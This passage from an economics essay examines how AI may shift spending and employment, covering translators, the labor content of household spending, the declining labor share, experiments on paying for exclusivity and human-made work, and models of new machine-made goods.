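Suppose a price cut quadruples the number of pages people have translated, machines translate 80 percent of them without help, and a human translator needs half as long as before for each remaining page. Employment falls by 60 percent (4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4), even though the elasticity of demand may be well above one. Translators would lose work because machines had replaced them, even though the market had grown, and a forecaster who blamed saturation would draw the wrong lesson for other products.

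The platform figures also cover only part of the trade. They leave out translators employed by hospitals or law firms, and a client who moves from a platform to an agency looks like lost demand. Separating the causes would require data on the total volume of translation, its price and the hours people spend on it, and a count of job postings provides none of these.

In creative work, buyers can gain from AI while the people who supplied them lose. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but readers still benefited from the wider choice, which differs from the app store evidence on software. Other researchers found that AI greatly expanded the supply of images in a stock image marketplace and crowded out established sellers. Neither result shows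 how many hours writers and photographers now work.

Bessen (2018) observes that the number of paralegals grew as law firms adopted software that searches documents for evidence. Cheaper searches may have led lawyers to go through more documents, and people still had to judge what the software found. This is only a correlation, and it predates the current generation of AI.

How much of a job AI takes over matters as much as demand for what the job produces. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over nearly everything operators did and sharply reduced their numbers, with a tool that only fills in professors' expense reports. In the second case, workers spend the time they save on the rest of their job, which reduces the loss of demand for their labor and may even reverse it.

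Of the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. Others vanished because demand for the service declined or the technology became obsolete. That record is reassuring about machines that do part of a job, but it is a poorer guide to AI that can deliver a finished translation. For such work, the first thing to estimate is the fraction of the product that will still involve a person.

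## Work out how much human labor the spending pays for

Forecasting pay from spending requires knowing what share of each purchase goes to workers' pay, and that share varies widely. Between 1982 and 2012, about 79 cents of each dollar Americans spent on education, excluding taxes, went to workers' pay, compared with 17 cents of each dollar they spent on housing. These averages come from the *Supplement to "The Race Between Preferences and Technology"* (Hubmer, 2023), the appendix to a study of what American consumers buy and who earns the money.

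### From a dollar to a paycheck

A restaurant's payroll covers only part of the work behind a meal, because people outside the restaurant grow the food and deliver it. Economists trace the rest with input–output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other industry and how much it pays its own workers. Every five years, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes detailed tables covering about 400 industries.

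Suppose a restaurant pays its staff 45 cents of each dollar it takes in, keeps 15 cents as profit and other income from capital, and spends 40 cents on food. Food producers pay their workers 36 cents of each dollar, keep 54 cents and spend 10 cents on restaurant meals. A diner's dollar then pays 45 cents to restaurant staff and 14.4 cents (36 percent of 40) to food workers. The food producers spend 4 of their 40 cents on restaurant meals, which pays restaurant staff another 1.8 cents, and so on in ever smaller rounds. In total, about 62 cents of the diner's dollar goes to workers.

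Nobody has to add up the rounds, because two equations give the answer directly:

R = 0.45 + 0.40 × F

F = 0.36 + 0.10 × R

R is the labor content of a restaurant meal and F that of food. They solve to 0.62 and 0.42. With 400 industries there are 400 equations, one for each good i:

θᵢ = βᵢ × wᵢ + (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ θⱼ

Here θᵢ is the labor content of good i, βᵢ is the fraction of revenue its industry keeps after paying suppliers, wᵢ is the fraction of that remainder paid to workers, and Γᵢⱼ is the fraction of the industry's purchases that come from supplier j.

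Counting labor across the whole supply chain avoids the common error of mistaking outsourcing for a drop in the labor needed to make a product. If a car company hires an outside firm to clean its factories, the car industry's payroll shrinks, but the same people may still do the same work, and a car takes the same amount of labor to make. The distinction matters because, as Gan found, much of the growth of services came from businesses reorganizing their work.

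Hubmer's figures depend on two assumptions. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay and partly a return on tools and a van, so Hubmer divides it in the same proportions as the rest of the industry. He also treats imports as if American firms had made them, which overstates how much of the money reaches American workers. When he separated out the imported part, labor content was lower, but the gap in labor content between rich and poor households' spending barely changed.

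### Two baskets

The next table applies Hubmer's average labor contents to two made-up households. Household A spends $30,000 a year and household B spends $120,000.

| Category | Labor content | Share of A's budget | Share of B's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 17.1% | 30% | 24% |
| Utilities | 43.4% | 15% | 8% |
| Food and clothing | 56.4% | 30% | 20% |
| Restaurants and hotels | 71.3% | 8% | 19% |
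| Health care | 74.9% | 15% | 19% |
| Education | 79.3% | 2% | 10% |
| **Whole basket** | | **47.1%** | **54.6%** |

A's spending supports about $14,100 of pay and B's about $65,500. Most of the difference comes from B spending more. If B divided its budget as A does, it would support $56,500 of pay, so B's more labor-intensive purchases add only about $9,000, or 16 percent.

More pay need not mean more jobs, as the oil study of hospitals suggested.

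### What richer households buy

Hubmer (2023), *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, does the same calculation with data on real households. A draft of the paper, Hubmer (2018), uses 91,894 households from the Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1980 to 2015, with heads aged 25 to 65. It matches their purchases to the labor content of 373 goods and services in six separate years between 1982 and 2007. The published version extends the labor-content data to 2012.

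In every decade, richer households bought a more labor-intensive mix of goods and services. The labor content of spending was 6 to 8 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of income than at the 10th. Hubmer then estimated an income elasticity for each good and found that goods with high labor content tend to be luxuries.

Part of the association between income elasticity and labor content could reflect taste, since richer people are also better educated and do different jobs. When Hubmer controlled for education and occupation, it fell by about a fifth. He also found that rich households do not favor goods with thin profit margins, a preference that would have raised measured labor content.

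The association nearly disappears if we divide spending only into manufactured goods and services, because the two have similar labor contents on average. Services include both housing, where most of the money goes to owners, and education, where most goes to staff. Dividing spending into nine sectors captures almost two thirds of the association, and 22 sectors capture more than 90 percent. So a forecast that services will grow, like those from the three-sector models, is little help in predicting whether labor's share will grow.

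The result depends heavily on the income elasticity of housing. The sector averages in Hubmer's supplement imply that doubling real income would raise labor's share of consumer spending by about 3.8 points if wages and the cost of capital rose equally. More than half of that gain comes from housing, which has very low labor content and, in his estimates, an income elasticity of only about 0.46. Aguiar and Bils estimate an elasticity of about 0.92, which would reduce the gain to about 2.0 points. The 1.3 implied by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's estimates would reduce it to 0.5 points.

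The swap is rough because the three studies group goods differently and use different methods. Hubmer shows that the tilt toward labor-intensive goods remains when he leaves out any one broad sector, including housing. But the size of the gain for workers depends heavily on whether people spend their extra income on bigger homes and better locations.

### Why the labor share fell anyway

The US labor share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell, though it should have risen if growth moves spending toward labor-intensive goods. Hubmer argues that it didn't rise because machines got cheaper and firms used more of them to make almost everything.

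The price of equipment and software, adjusted for quality, fell by 3.3 percent a year relative to consumer prices between 1950 and 1982, and by 6.3 percent a year from then until 2007. A lower price of machines does not automatically reduce labor's share, since a firm might buy more machines and still spend less on them. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, η, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines as machines get relatively cheaper:

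capital's share ÷ labor's share = a constant × (wage ÷ cost of capital)^(η − 1)

If η is above one, the share of income going to machines rises as they get cheaper. Hubmer estimates η at about 1.35 in the draft and 1.39 in the published version. At 1.35, halving the cost of capital relative to wages lowers a labor share of 60 percent to 54 percent.

Hubmer estimates η by comparing 362 of the goods in his panel. Some require a lot of equipment, while others require mostly buildings, whose price did not fall much. Labor content fell more for the equipment-intensive goods. Between 1982 and 2007, labor content fell by an average of 2.1 points a decade, and differences in equipment use account for the whole decline.

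Most earlier research put η below one, which would mean that cheaper machines raise labor's share. Hubmer's estimate is higher partly because it includes more ways to replace labor, such as buying parts from a more automated supplier. He tested whether rising profit margins could explain the result, but controlling for them barely changed the estimate. Allowing technology to improve faster in some industries than in others lowered it only to about 1.32.

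The draft's model combines both forces to account for the change in the labor share.

| Change in the labor share, in percentage points | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replace labor with capital | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Richer households buy more labor-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Households switch to goods that got cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Model total | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
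| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

The income effect was about as strong each year after 1982 as before. What changed was the speed at which firms replaced labor.

The published data show the same thing without relying on the model. Between 1982 and 2012, changes in what people bought raised the labor content of American consumption by 3.0 points, but the labor content of the goods themselves fell by 8.5 points, for a net decline of 5.5. The labor content of investment goods, such as machinery and buildings, fell by 13.1 points, and no shift in the mix of investment offset it.

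Suppose household A becomes as rich as household B over 30 years and adopts B's budget, while the labor content of every category falls by 8.5 points. The new budget alone would have raised the labor content of A's spending from 47.1 to 54.6 percent, but it ends up at 46.1 percent. A smaller part of each dollar reaches workers than before, even though the household spends a larger share of its budget on health care, restaurants and education. The pay its spending supports still almost quadruples, from $14,100 to $55,300, because it spends four times as much.

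Hubmer's theory also gives a break-even point for the two forces:

change in labor share = g × Cov − (η − 1) × θ × (1 − θ) × (wage growth − growth in the cost of capital)

Here g is growth in real income, θ is the labor share, and Cov is the covariance between income elasticity and labor content, which is about 0.054 in the sector averages. η also includes consumers' switching between goods, which raises it slightly, to about 1.38. Wages and the cost of capital are measured per unit of useful work, so a machine that does twice as much for the same price counts as half as expensive. With these values, the labor share falls whenever the cost of capital drops relative to wages by more than about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent of income growth. Using Aguiar and Bils's elasticity for housing lowers that threshold to about 0.3 percent.

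AI could easily exceed either threshold. If incomes grew by 5 percent a year, a 3 percent annual fall in the relative cost of capital would be enough to cancel the effect of richer households' tastes. The formula describes gradual substitution at a constant η, but AI may raise η by letting firms replace workers in tasks that machines previously couldn't do.

The finding that labor's share fell mainly within industries is well supported. *Trends in Factor Shares* reports that within-industry declines account for most of the fall across countries and most of the differences between them. The cause is less settled. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that the published explanations add up to many times the actual decline. They attribute much of this excess to studies that compare industries or firms at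 one time and apply the result to the whole economy. Hubmer's estimates of both forces rely on such comparisons, so their sizes, 7.7 and 11.6 points, are less certain than their directions.

Imas takes this study as evidence that labor's share can shrink while demand for labor-intensive services remains large. Trammell suspects that the invention of new products explains part of the decline.

### Who gets the pay

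Labor content measures how much pay a dollar of spending supports, but not whether that pay goes to a surgeon, a bookkeeper or a cleaner. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* found that rising incomes favor high- and low-skilled work. A Washington think tank's summary of an early version (ITIF, 2019) gives education and health services as examples of sectors that grow faster than the rest of the economy as incomes rise.

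Comin and colleagues measure this income channel by running the same economic shocks through two versions of a model, one in which households buy a different mix of things as they get richer and one in which income has no effect on the mix (homothetic preferences). The income channel is the difference between the two results. In both versions, workers can change occupations when relative pay changes, which reduces the effect on wages and increases the effect on hours. About a quarter of the channel comes from incomes becoming more unequal, and the rest from incomes rising on average.

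By this measure, the income channel explains 210 percent of the rise in low-skilled workers' relative wages. The figure exceeds 100 percent because other forces lowered those relative wages. Suppose low-skilled pay rose by 2 percent relative to middle-skilled pay, and the income channel alone would have raised it by 4.2 percent. The channel then explains 210 percent of the rise, and the other forces together explain minus 110 percent. Similarly, in Hubmer's table, the replacement of labor by capital is 176 percent of the actual fall in the labor share.

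Such percentages are poor measures of importance. If the other forces had been a little stronger and low-skilled pay had risen by only 1 percent, the same channel would account for 420 percent of the rise. If they had been strong enough to make low-skilled pay fall, the percentage would be negative, even though richer customers were helping these workers just as much.

The estimates for low-skilled workers have also shrunk as the model developed. *Income-driven Labor Market Polarization* (Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, 2020) attributed 64 percent of the rise in low-skilled occupations' share of employment to rising incomes. The 2026 version attributed 51 percent of the rise in low-skilled workers' share of hours to the same cause. The figure for high-skilled work barely changed, from 28 to 26 percent. The 2020 study also found that rising incomes were similarly important in Western Europe.

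*Labor Market Polarization and Inequality*, which also models workers' choice of occupation, challenges the wage results more directly. It concludes that changes in relative wages since 1980 do not reflect changes in relative demand, though it finds that demand had important effects on employment shares. The figures for hours are therefore a safer basis for a forecast than the 210 percent.

### When AI does part of the service

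Labor content reflects how people produce services today. Education's 79 cents includes pay for admissions officers, accountants and textbook editors as well as teachers, and health care's 75 cents includes pay for claims processors. Input–output tables record each industry's total pay but don't divide it by task, so they can't show how much goes to people who meet students or patients.

In the comments on his own essay, Imas concedes to Trammell that many tasks in care, education and hospitality are not relational and that machines may take them over. He still expects the jobs to survive, because customers will come to pay mainly for the human part and workers can spend more time on it.

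The effect on pay depends on what providers do with the time they save. Suppose AI can do the tasks that account for half of workers' pay for a course, at a tenth of the cost. Before automation, workers receive $793 of the price of a $1,000 course.

| What happens after automation | Price | Pay per course | Labor content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff spend the saved time with students | $1,040 | $793 | 76% |
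| The college cuts staff and lowers the price | $643 | $397 | 62% |
| The college cuts staff and keeps the price | $1,000 | $397 | 40% |

Labor content alone understates the drop in pay in the middle row. It falls by about a fifth, but pay per course falls by half because the price also falls. To keep total pay the same, the college would have to sell twice as many courses at a price 36 percent lower, which requires a price elasticity of about 1.6. Imas's argument corresponds to the top row, where buyers pay slightly more for a course with much more personal attention.

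A forecaster can start with today's labor content, but should then estimate how much of the pay goes to work that AI could do, and whether buyers would pay for more human time in place of that work. Education and health care have the highest labor content among the large categories of spending, so they also have the most pay to lose if buyers would not pay for more human time.

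## Decide which goods people will still want from people

Teachers, nurses and waiters could keep their jobs even after machines can do most of their tasks, if enough customers value a person's attention and not only the lesson, the treatment or the meal. Imas makes the fullest case that enough customers do.

Imas starts from what Keynes called relative needs, which rising living standards don't satisfy. Following the French thinker René Girard, he argues that people want things, such as an Armani suit, partly because others want them, and want them even more when others can't have them.

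Mass-produced goods satisfy these wants poorly because a factory can always make another copy, and a person's involvement is harder to copy. Imas therefore expects that when AI makes standardized goods cheap, households will spend their spare money where the person is part of what they are buying. He counts care, education, hospitality, therapy, craft and many local services in this relational sector, and estimates that it now has nearly 50 million American jobs, about three in ten.

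He accepts that labor's share of income may fall even if the sector stays large. He thinks his claim fits rich countries best, because many poorer ones depend on making the commodities that AI would make cheaper.

An obvious objection is that industrialization put most artisans out of work. Imas replies that households then were too poor to pay for more than the function of a shirt or a chair, and that demand can return to human work once the functional version costs almost nothing. But clothes have been cheap in rich countries for decades, and hand weaving and tailoring have not become large employers again, which is some evidence against this reply.

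The figure of 50 million also needs care because it counts everyone in those sectors, including people who process insurance claims. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that nobody has the data to sort relational jobs from others. He proposed asking customers what they would pay for a service that machines provide entirely, and what they would pay if a person did one part of it, such as a doctor delivering the diagnosis. If half the paid hours in these sectors involve customers, and customers would pay to keep a person in half of those, the 50 million jobs would shrink to 12.5 million. Both halves are made-up numbers, but there are no published figures to replace them. Workers could use the freed hours to give customers more personal attention, which could offset some of the loss if customers paid for it.

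### Paying for what others can't have

The laboratory evidence for comparative wants comes from Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. They model what a person will bid for an object when the seller has shut some other people out:

bid = own value + α × the expected amount by which the keenest excluded person values it more

α measures how much the bidder enjoys having what someone else wanted more. If I value a T-shirt at $3, the excluded person who wants it most values it at $5, and α is 0.9, I bid $4.80. If the excluded people all value the shirt less than I do, I bid $3.

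In the first experiment, 118 people in a university laboratory could buy a custom T-shirt with money they had just earned. Each wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew the price at random, so participants had no reason to understate their maximum. In some sessions, a die roll first excluded one person in a group of four, two in a group of six or three in a group of eight. Median willingness to pay was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when some people had been excluded.

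A second experiment, with 274 participants, auctioned one shirt in each group. Randomly excluding people from the bidding raised the average bid by 78 cents, even though less competition should lower the price. The increase was large, since the average bid across all sessions was $1.41. Bids rose much less when the experimenters excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, as the model predicts.

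The other two experiments took place online, where participants were anonymous and had nobody to impress. In one, 446 participants bid on an art print, knowing that coin flips might exclude one, two or three others. If they knew the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, they bid 68 cents more with three people at risk of exclusion than with one, on a base of $3.67. About half of the people in this situation raised their bids, 29 percent didn't change them and 20 percent lowered them. If participants knew the others wanted the print less, exclusion made no difference. In the last experiment, which had 100 participants, the median rose from $4 to $6 with a 40 percent chance of exclusion. Imas's essay says the median "nearly doubles" there too, but that describes only the first study.

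These results are good evidence that people enjoy exclusivity for its own sake. They are weaker evidence that spending on it will grow faster than income, which the forecast requires. If growth doubled what everybody would pay for the plain T-shirt, the formula would also double the exclusivity part, and that part's share of the price would stay the same. That share would rise only if richer people cared more about exclusion, and none of the four experiments varied income. The results also don't depend on human labor, since a shop can refuse customers for a factory-made shirt.

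Imas connects exclusivity to human work through a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for art prints. Making a print the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints and 21 percent to that of AI-made ones. Imas told Patel that the larger edition had 500 copies. He also said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which doesn't match the 21 percent in his essay. If the essay is right, a seller could get about half of the exclusivity premium without employing an artist, by promising to print only one copy of an AI-made work.

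### From prints to nurses

Art prints suit experiments because researchers can keep the picture the same and change only the story about its origin. In most relational jobs, replacing the person with a machine also changes the service. A patient cares whether the nurse notices a bad reaction to a drug, and if a machine detected these reactions more often, many patients would presumably accept a worse conversation.

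The motive is different too. Patients may value a nurse for warmth, or for the sense that someone is responsible for them, but few value a nurse more because other patients have none. Imas described the first motive to Patel as an intrinsic preference for empathy and connection. But he bases his claim that these wants never run out on comparison and exclusivity, which apply best to art, fashion and expensive restaurants. The 50 million jobs are mostly in care, teaching and hospitality, where people may want only so much attention, as they want only so much food.

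Parents pay for schooling partly for the learning and partly to get their children ahead of others. A forecast should treat these motives separately, because demand for the learning could move to a good enough software tutor.

The print experiment could also understate the premium for human work in services such as nursing. Buyers never meet the person who made the print, but patients spend days with a nurse, and the premium could be larger where customer and worker know each other. This is a reasonable guess, but the print experiment can't test it.

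### What people say and what they pay

Surveys find strong support for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for the AI equivalent. Many experiments find that people rate the same piece lower when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews such results for paintings, music and news headlines, and some hold even among participants who said they could not tell the human and AI works apart. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, a real connection to its maker, and the maker's own experience.

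Part of the effect may come from contrast. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people saw more creative value in the same human-made piece when they compared it with works labeled as AI-made than when they compared it with other human-made works. According to Columbia Business School's summary, participants did not value the piece more highly when nobody mentioned AI. Art that a person made with AI ranked between human-made and AI-made art. This suggests that artists gain from AI competitors as long as buyers know which works are AI-made.

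Rating a work costs people nothing, though, and their ratings are a poor guide to what they will pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who believed an AI wrote it judged the content to be worse. But they spent as long reading it as the other group, and were willing to give up as much money and do as much work to finish it.

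The most direct test so far is a market for computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 296 people each design three small games by instructing an AI coding agent. A language model designed other games alone, with one attempt at each. Participants then stated what they would pay, up to a dollar, to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of the plain game it was based on, and their answers determined what the producers earned. On average, they offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. In two further studies, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, made games, and 549 new buyers valued them. The professionals' games were rated higher in quality than the amateurs' but still lost to the AI's.

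Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers who had designed each game and left others to guess. The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents among buyers who didn't know and 6.0 cents among those who did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human games either. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents around the 0.8-cent difference between informed and uninformed buyers, so the data can't exclude a human premium of up to about 7 cents. That would be nearly a fifth of the price of a human game and about enough to cancel the AI's advantage.

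This is the only study here in which the machine's product was better and buyers knew its origin and paid with their own money. Some features of the study made a premium for human work less likely to appear. The "human" games came from people working with an AI, and Imas reports that any AI involvement makes a work feel less exclusive. A one-minute game also has no rare original, and the buyer never meets the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the result to apply to mid-level creative jobs but are less sure about music or books, where stars dominate.

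Image sales, where AI has crowded out established sellers, also fit this pattern. Stanford's business school describes research by Goldberg and Lam on an online marketplace that labels AI-made images, where sales still rose after those images arrived. Few customers care about the artist behind a stock image, so the finding is weak evidence about portraits or concerts. In *Valuing AI Art*, Heinrich (2026) registered a series of auctions of art and of mugs with poems on them, in which only some bidders learn whether a person or an AI made the work. Results from real bids on physical objects would help settle how far the Imas and Mandel finding extends.

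### When buyers can't tell

A premium for human work also requires buyers to know which work is human. In the game market, people who had not been told who designed a game put the chance that it was human-made at 59.3 percent for the AI's games and 58.2 percent for the human ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Similarly, according to the subtitle of *Beauty Is Human*, people who love a piece of AI art tend to think a human made it.

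That gives sellers a reason to pass off machine work as human. Some shirtmakers already sell factory-made shirts with embroidered initials, which give them the look of handwork. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to emerge. Trustworthy certificates would help, but certifying the work would probably employ far fewer people than doing it.

A machine is much harder to pass off as a human in person. Nobody will soon mistake one for the nurse who changes a dressing. Online tutors, text-message counselors and telephone advisers are easier to imitate, so human jobs in these fields depend more on rules that require businesses to disclose their use of AI. A forecaster can treat physical presence as a sign that a preference for people, where one exists, will translate into pay for human workers.

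### Therapy, medicine and advice

For the services that matter most to employment, the evidence mostly covers what people say they want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had already used AI about 45 tasks, from booking travel to getting help with emotional distress. Respondents were most willing to give AI travel and communication tasks, and least willing to give it mental health, physical health and professional tasks. Those who trusted the AI more, had already used it for the same task, or expected to save money wanted more automation. In written answers, many favored letting AI do much of the work while a person kept the final say.

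That ranking fits Imas's list of relational jobs fairly well. But the person who keeps the final say is often the user, and a refusal to delegate to AI creates a job only if the alternative is a paid person. People who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation, and someone who prefers to write their own therapy journal won't hire a writer. The link between past AI use and willingness to delegate also suggests that some reluctance could fade with experience, although people who liked the idea from the start may have tried it sooner.

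*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support does better only for people who choose it, but changes preferences even among those who don't. If so, forecasters should not assume that people who say in a survey today that they are reluctant to use an AI therapist will still be reluctant after using one.

Truck drivers are an easier case, because even Imas expects little human premium for them. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, that their jobs may disappear because nothing in the work is relational. Taxi drivers are harder to classify. Some passengers enjoy a chat and others would pay to avoid one, so the premium can be positive for one customer and negative for another.

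Imas also points to what the very richest people do, since money doesn't constrain them. They buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, and they spend a lot of time talking to other people on podcasts and social media. Making the clothes and food employs people, but talking to people on social media satisfies the wish for human company without employing anyone to provide it. This is a problem for any forecast that counts that wish as demand for labor.

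### Starbucks

Imas opens his essay with Starbucks, which sells one of the most standardized products in the economy and could automate most of the work. The company tried running its cafés with fewer workers and more automation and decided this was a mistake. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. Starbucks is now hiring more baristas per store and rolling back automation.

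The story illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence for it. Starbucks changed several things at once, including chairs and ceramic cups, which need no extra staff. More baristas also shorten queues, and customers would like shorter queues just as much if machines were responsible. We don't know how similar cafés would have done without the changes, and the explanation comes from the executive who made them. One chain's choice also doesn't show how many customers would pay more for a coffee from a person if an equally good machine stood next to the counter. Starbucks told *Fortune* that it will expand the use of AI where it improves the coffeehouse, so the policy could change again.

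### Preference, law and technical limits

A person may do a job today for reasons unrelated to customers' preferences. The reason matters for a forecast because each kind of protection from automation ends differently.

| Why a person does the work | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers prefer a person | Singing at a wedding | Tastes change, or the price gap gets too large |
| The law requires a person | Signing a prescription | A legislature or regulator changes the rule |
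| Machines can't yet do it well | Bathing a frail patient at home | Better robots |

Many jobs combine all three. A hospital nurse does some work that only a licensed person may do, some that no robot can do, and some, such as sitting with a frightened patient, that the patient might want from a person even if a robot could do it. Only this last kind of work strictly belongs in Imas's relational sector.

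Delays in releasing an AI tool can be mistaken for a preference for human work. Lichtenberg describes a data scientist at a medical nonprofit who used ChatGPT to build a calculator of cancer patients' survival risk in about a month, then needed about four years to bring it to the public. The article presents this as a case of human relationships limiting what AI can do. But it attributes the delay to legal review, grant applications and dealings with the National Institutes of Health, none of which shows that patients would prefer a person to do the calculation.

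Over ten years, all three reasons can protect jobs, and technical limits may well protect the most. Over forty years, counting on technical limits would be rash. Legal requirements can last as long as voters want them to, and voters may require human teachers or judges for reasons that no individual customer would pay for. But requiring a person doesn't make the service more attractive, so demand could shrink as unregulated alternatives improve.

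### How large the premium has to be

A preference for human work saves a job only if it is large enough to cover the extra cost of a person's time. Suppose a human tutor costs $60 an hour and software that teaches equally well costs $2. A family values an hour with the software at $40. If we apply the 44 percent exclusivity premium from the prints, the family values an hour with the human tutor at $57.60. The tutor adds $17.60 of value and $58 of cost, so the family buys the software. It would hire the tutor only if it valued that hour at $98 or more, a premium of 145 percent.

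Finding a premium in the experiments therefore can't settle which goods people will still want from people. The experiments compare human and machine versions at similar prices, whereas automation makes the machine version cheaper. But even if the software became free, the required premium would rise only from 145 to 150 percent, because the family could never save more than the tutor's whole fee. Once machines are this cheap, further price cuts pose little threat, though better machines do. Better lessons would not change the family's choice if the value of the human touch stayed at $17.60, but that value would shrink if the software also became good company.

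Sharing a worker greatly reduces the cost to each customer. A teacher who costs $60 an hour costs $2.40 per pupil in a class of 25, and the family above would happily pay that to have a person in the room. The human premium therefore covers the cost more easily for concerts, classes, cafés and guided tours than for private tutoring. But the services where the premium covers the cost most easily also create the fewest jobs per customer. A thousand hours of private tutoring take a thousand hours of work, while a class of 25 receives the same total hours of teaching from 40 hours of work.

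Rising incomes increase demand for company and attention less than one might expect, because if wages rise at the same pace, an hour of somebody's time also becomes more expensive. Demand for private service grows most easily among customers whose incomes rise faster than the wages of the people who serve them.

### Human time as a status symbol

On one version of the status argument, which goes further than Imas does, demand for human work would survive complete automation because the work is costly and so proves what the buyer can afford. If everyone owned a machine that could make any product for free, designer shoes would no longer set anybody apart, because the neighbors could have the same pair. People who still cared about their rank would look for something the machine couldn't make more of, and other people's time is an obvious candidate, since each of us has only 24 hours a day.

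The argument is right that rank never becomes abundant, but it is less convincing that people would display rank by buying ordinary workers' time. They could also compete for old paintings or beachfront land, which employ almost nobody. Buying someone's time brings status only if others can't easily do the same. An evening of a famous chef's time would qualify, but if millions of displaced workers offered to cook for a living, having a cook might impress nobody. Customers would still hire people for cheap services, but more for convenience than prestige, and at low pay.

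Critics of Imas's essay worry about a version of this outcome, in which a few owners of machines receive most of the income and many more people apply to be their cooks, trainers and nannies than the owners will hire. Suppose ten owners in a town of a thousand each employ 20 people full time. That makes 200 jobs, and the other 790 people have to find customers among themselves and the 200. They can to some extent, since people who earn similar wages can cut each other's hair and teach each other's children, but only if at least some of them have income to begin with.

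The amount of money that reaches ordinary customers affects how good these jobs are, as well as how many there are. A hairdresser with two hundred clients can afford to lose a rude one, but a private cook with one employer can't. If people owned a share of the machines, or had some other income, they could also turn down the worst jobs, and anyone who wanted personal service would have to offer better terms.

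## Allow for new machine-made goods and other scarce things

People can keep their taste for human service and still spend a shrinking share of their budgets on it, because there are always more things to buy. Partly for this reason, Trammell's Forethought essay of March 2026 predicts that the taste for human service will only slow the fall in labor's share. He calls a good human-intrinsic if by its nature only a person can supply it, such as a concert by human performers. The essay is about a world in which machines can do everything people can, including inventing products, starting businesses and guessing what customers will like. Until machines can do all that, people will also have work that machines can't do.

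### A ceiling that rises

Labor ended up with 99 percent of spending in the bounded model because the most that machine-made goods could ever add to a person's life was fixed. Trammell lets this ceiling, N, rise as new products appear:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is again the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and L, the quantity of human-provided goods, stays at 1. A higher N raises the most that machine-made goods can add, and people also tire of them more slowly. One more unit of machine-made goods adds e^(−K/N) to utility, so if prices are proportional to marginal utility,

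labor's share of spending = e^(−1) ÷ [e^(−1) + K × e^(−K/N)]

If N stays equal to K as K grows, e^(−K/N) is always e^(−1) and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + K). Labor then gets 9 percent of spending when K is 10 and 1 percent when K is 100. The table compares this case with a fixed ceiling and with one that rises tenfold each time K rises a hundredfold.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labor's share, ceiling fixed at 10 | Labor's share, ceiling rises more slowly than K | Labor's share, ceiling equal to K |
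|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

Slow invention only postpones the shift toward human work. The ceiling has to rise about eighteenfold to hold labor's share at 9 percent while K rises from 10 to 1,000. If the ceiling rises faster, labor's share falls.

The table includes only what people pay for finished units, but someone also has to be paid for the inventions. If machine owners collected the full value of the higher ceiling as well as the value of the units, labor's share in the middle column at K = 1,000 would be 0.4 percent instead of 89 percent. Trammell expects research to take a growing share of income, because no quantity of old products makes up for missing new ones. Research and development has already grown from less than 1 percent of US GDP before 1950 to 3.5 percent.

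Inventors rarely collect the full value of what they invent, since patents expire and rivals copy. Much of today's research spending pays scientists and engineers, so a rising research share helps workers until machines do the research. Labor's share therefore depends on patent law, who does the inventing, and how fast new products appear.

### Songs, soda and computing power

Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They see that few people sing for a living, but they reason that horses, cheese and yurts will get cheaper until everyone has enough, while a song will always take as much labor as before. They conclude that people will eventually spend nearly all their money on songs. A thousand years later, the share spent on singers is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, arts, entertainment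 and recreation make up 1.1 percent of GDP, and the sector's wages make up less than 0.6 percent.

The story shows that new products can keep a human-intrinsic good from dominating the economy. It is a thought experiment, though, and Trammell told Patel that he is no expert on Mongolia. It is also weak evidence about labor's share, because until now people have had to build cars and smartphones. The singers' share stayed near zero while workers as a whole kept earning more than half of all income.

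Trammell's other main analogy is Coca-Cola Original, which by his figures had over 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20 percent today. The company is in a stronger position than workers because it can limit supply to whatever quantity earns the most, which workers could do only through a single union covering every industry. But the more people were willing to pay for Coke, the more a competitor could earn by inventing a drink that some of them liked nearly as much.

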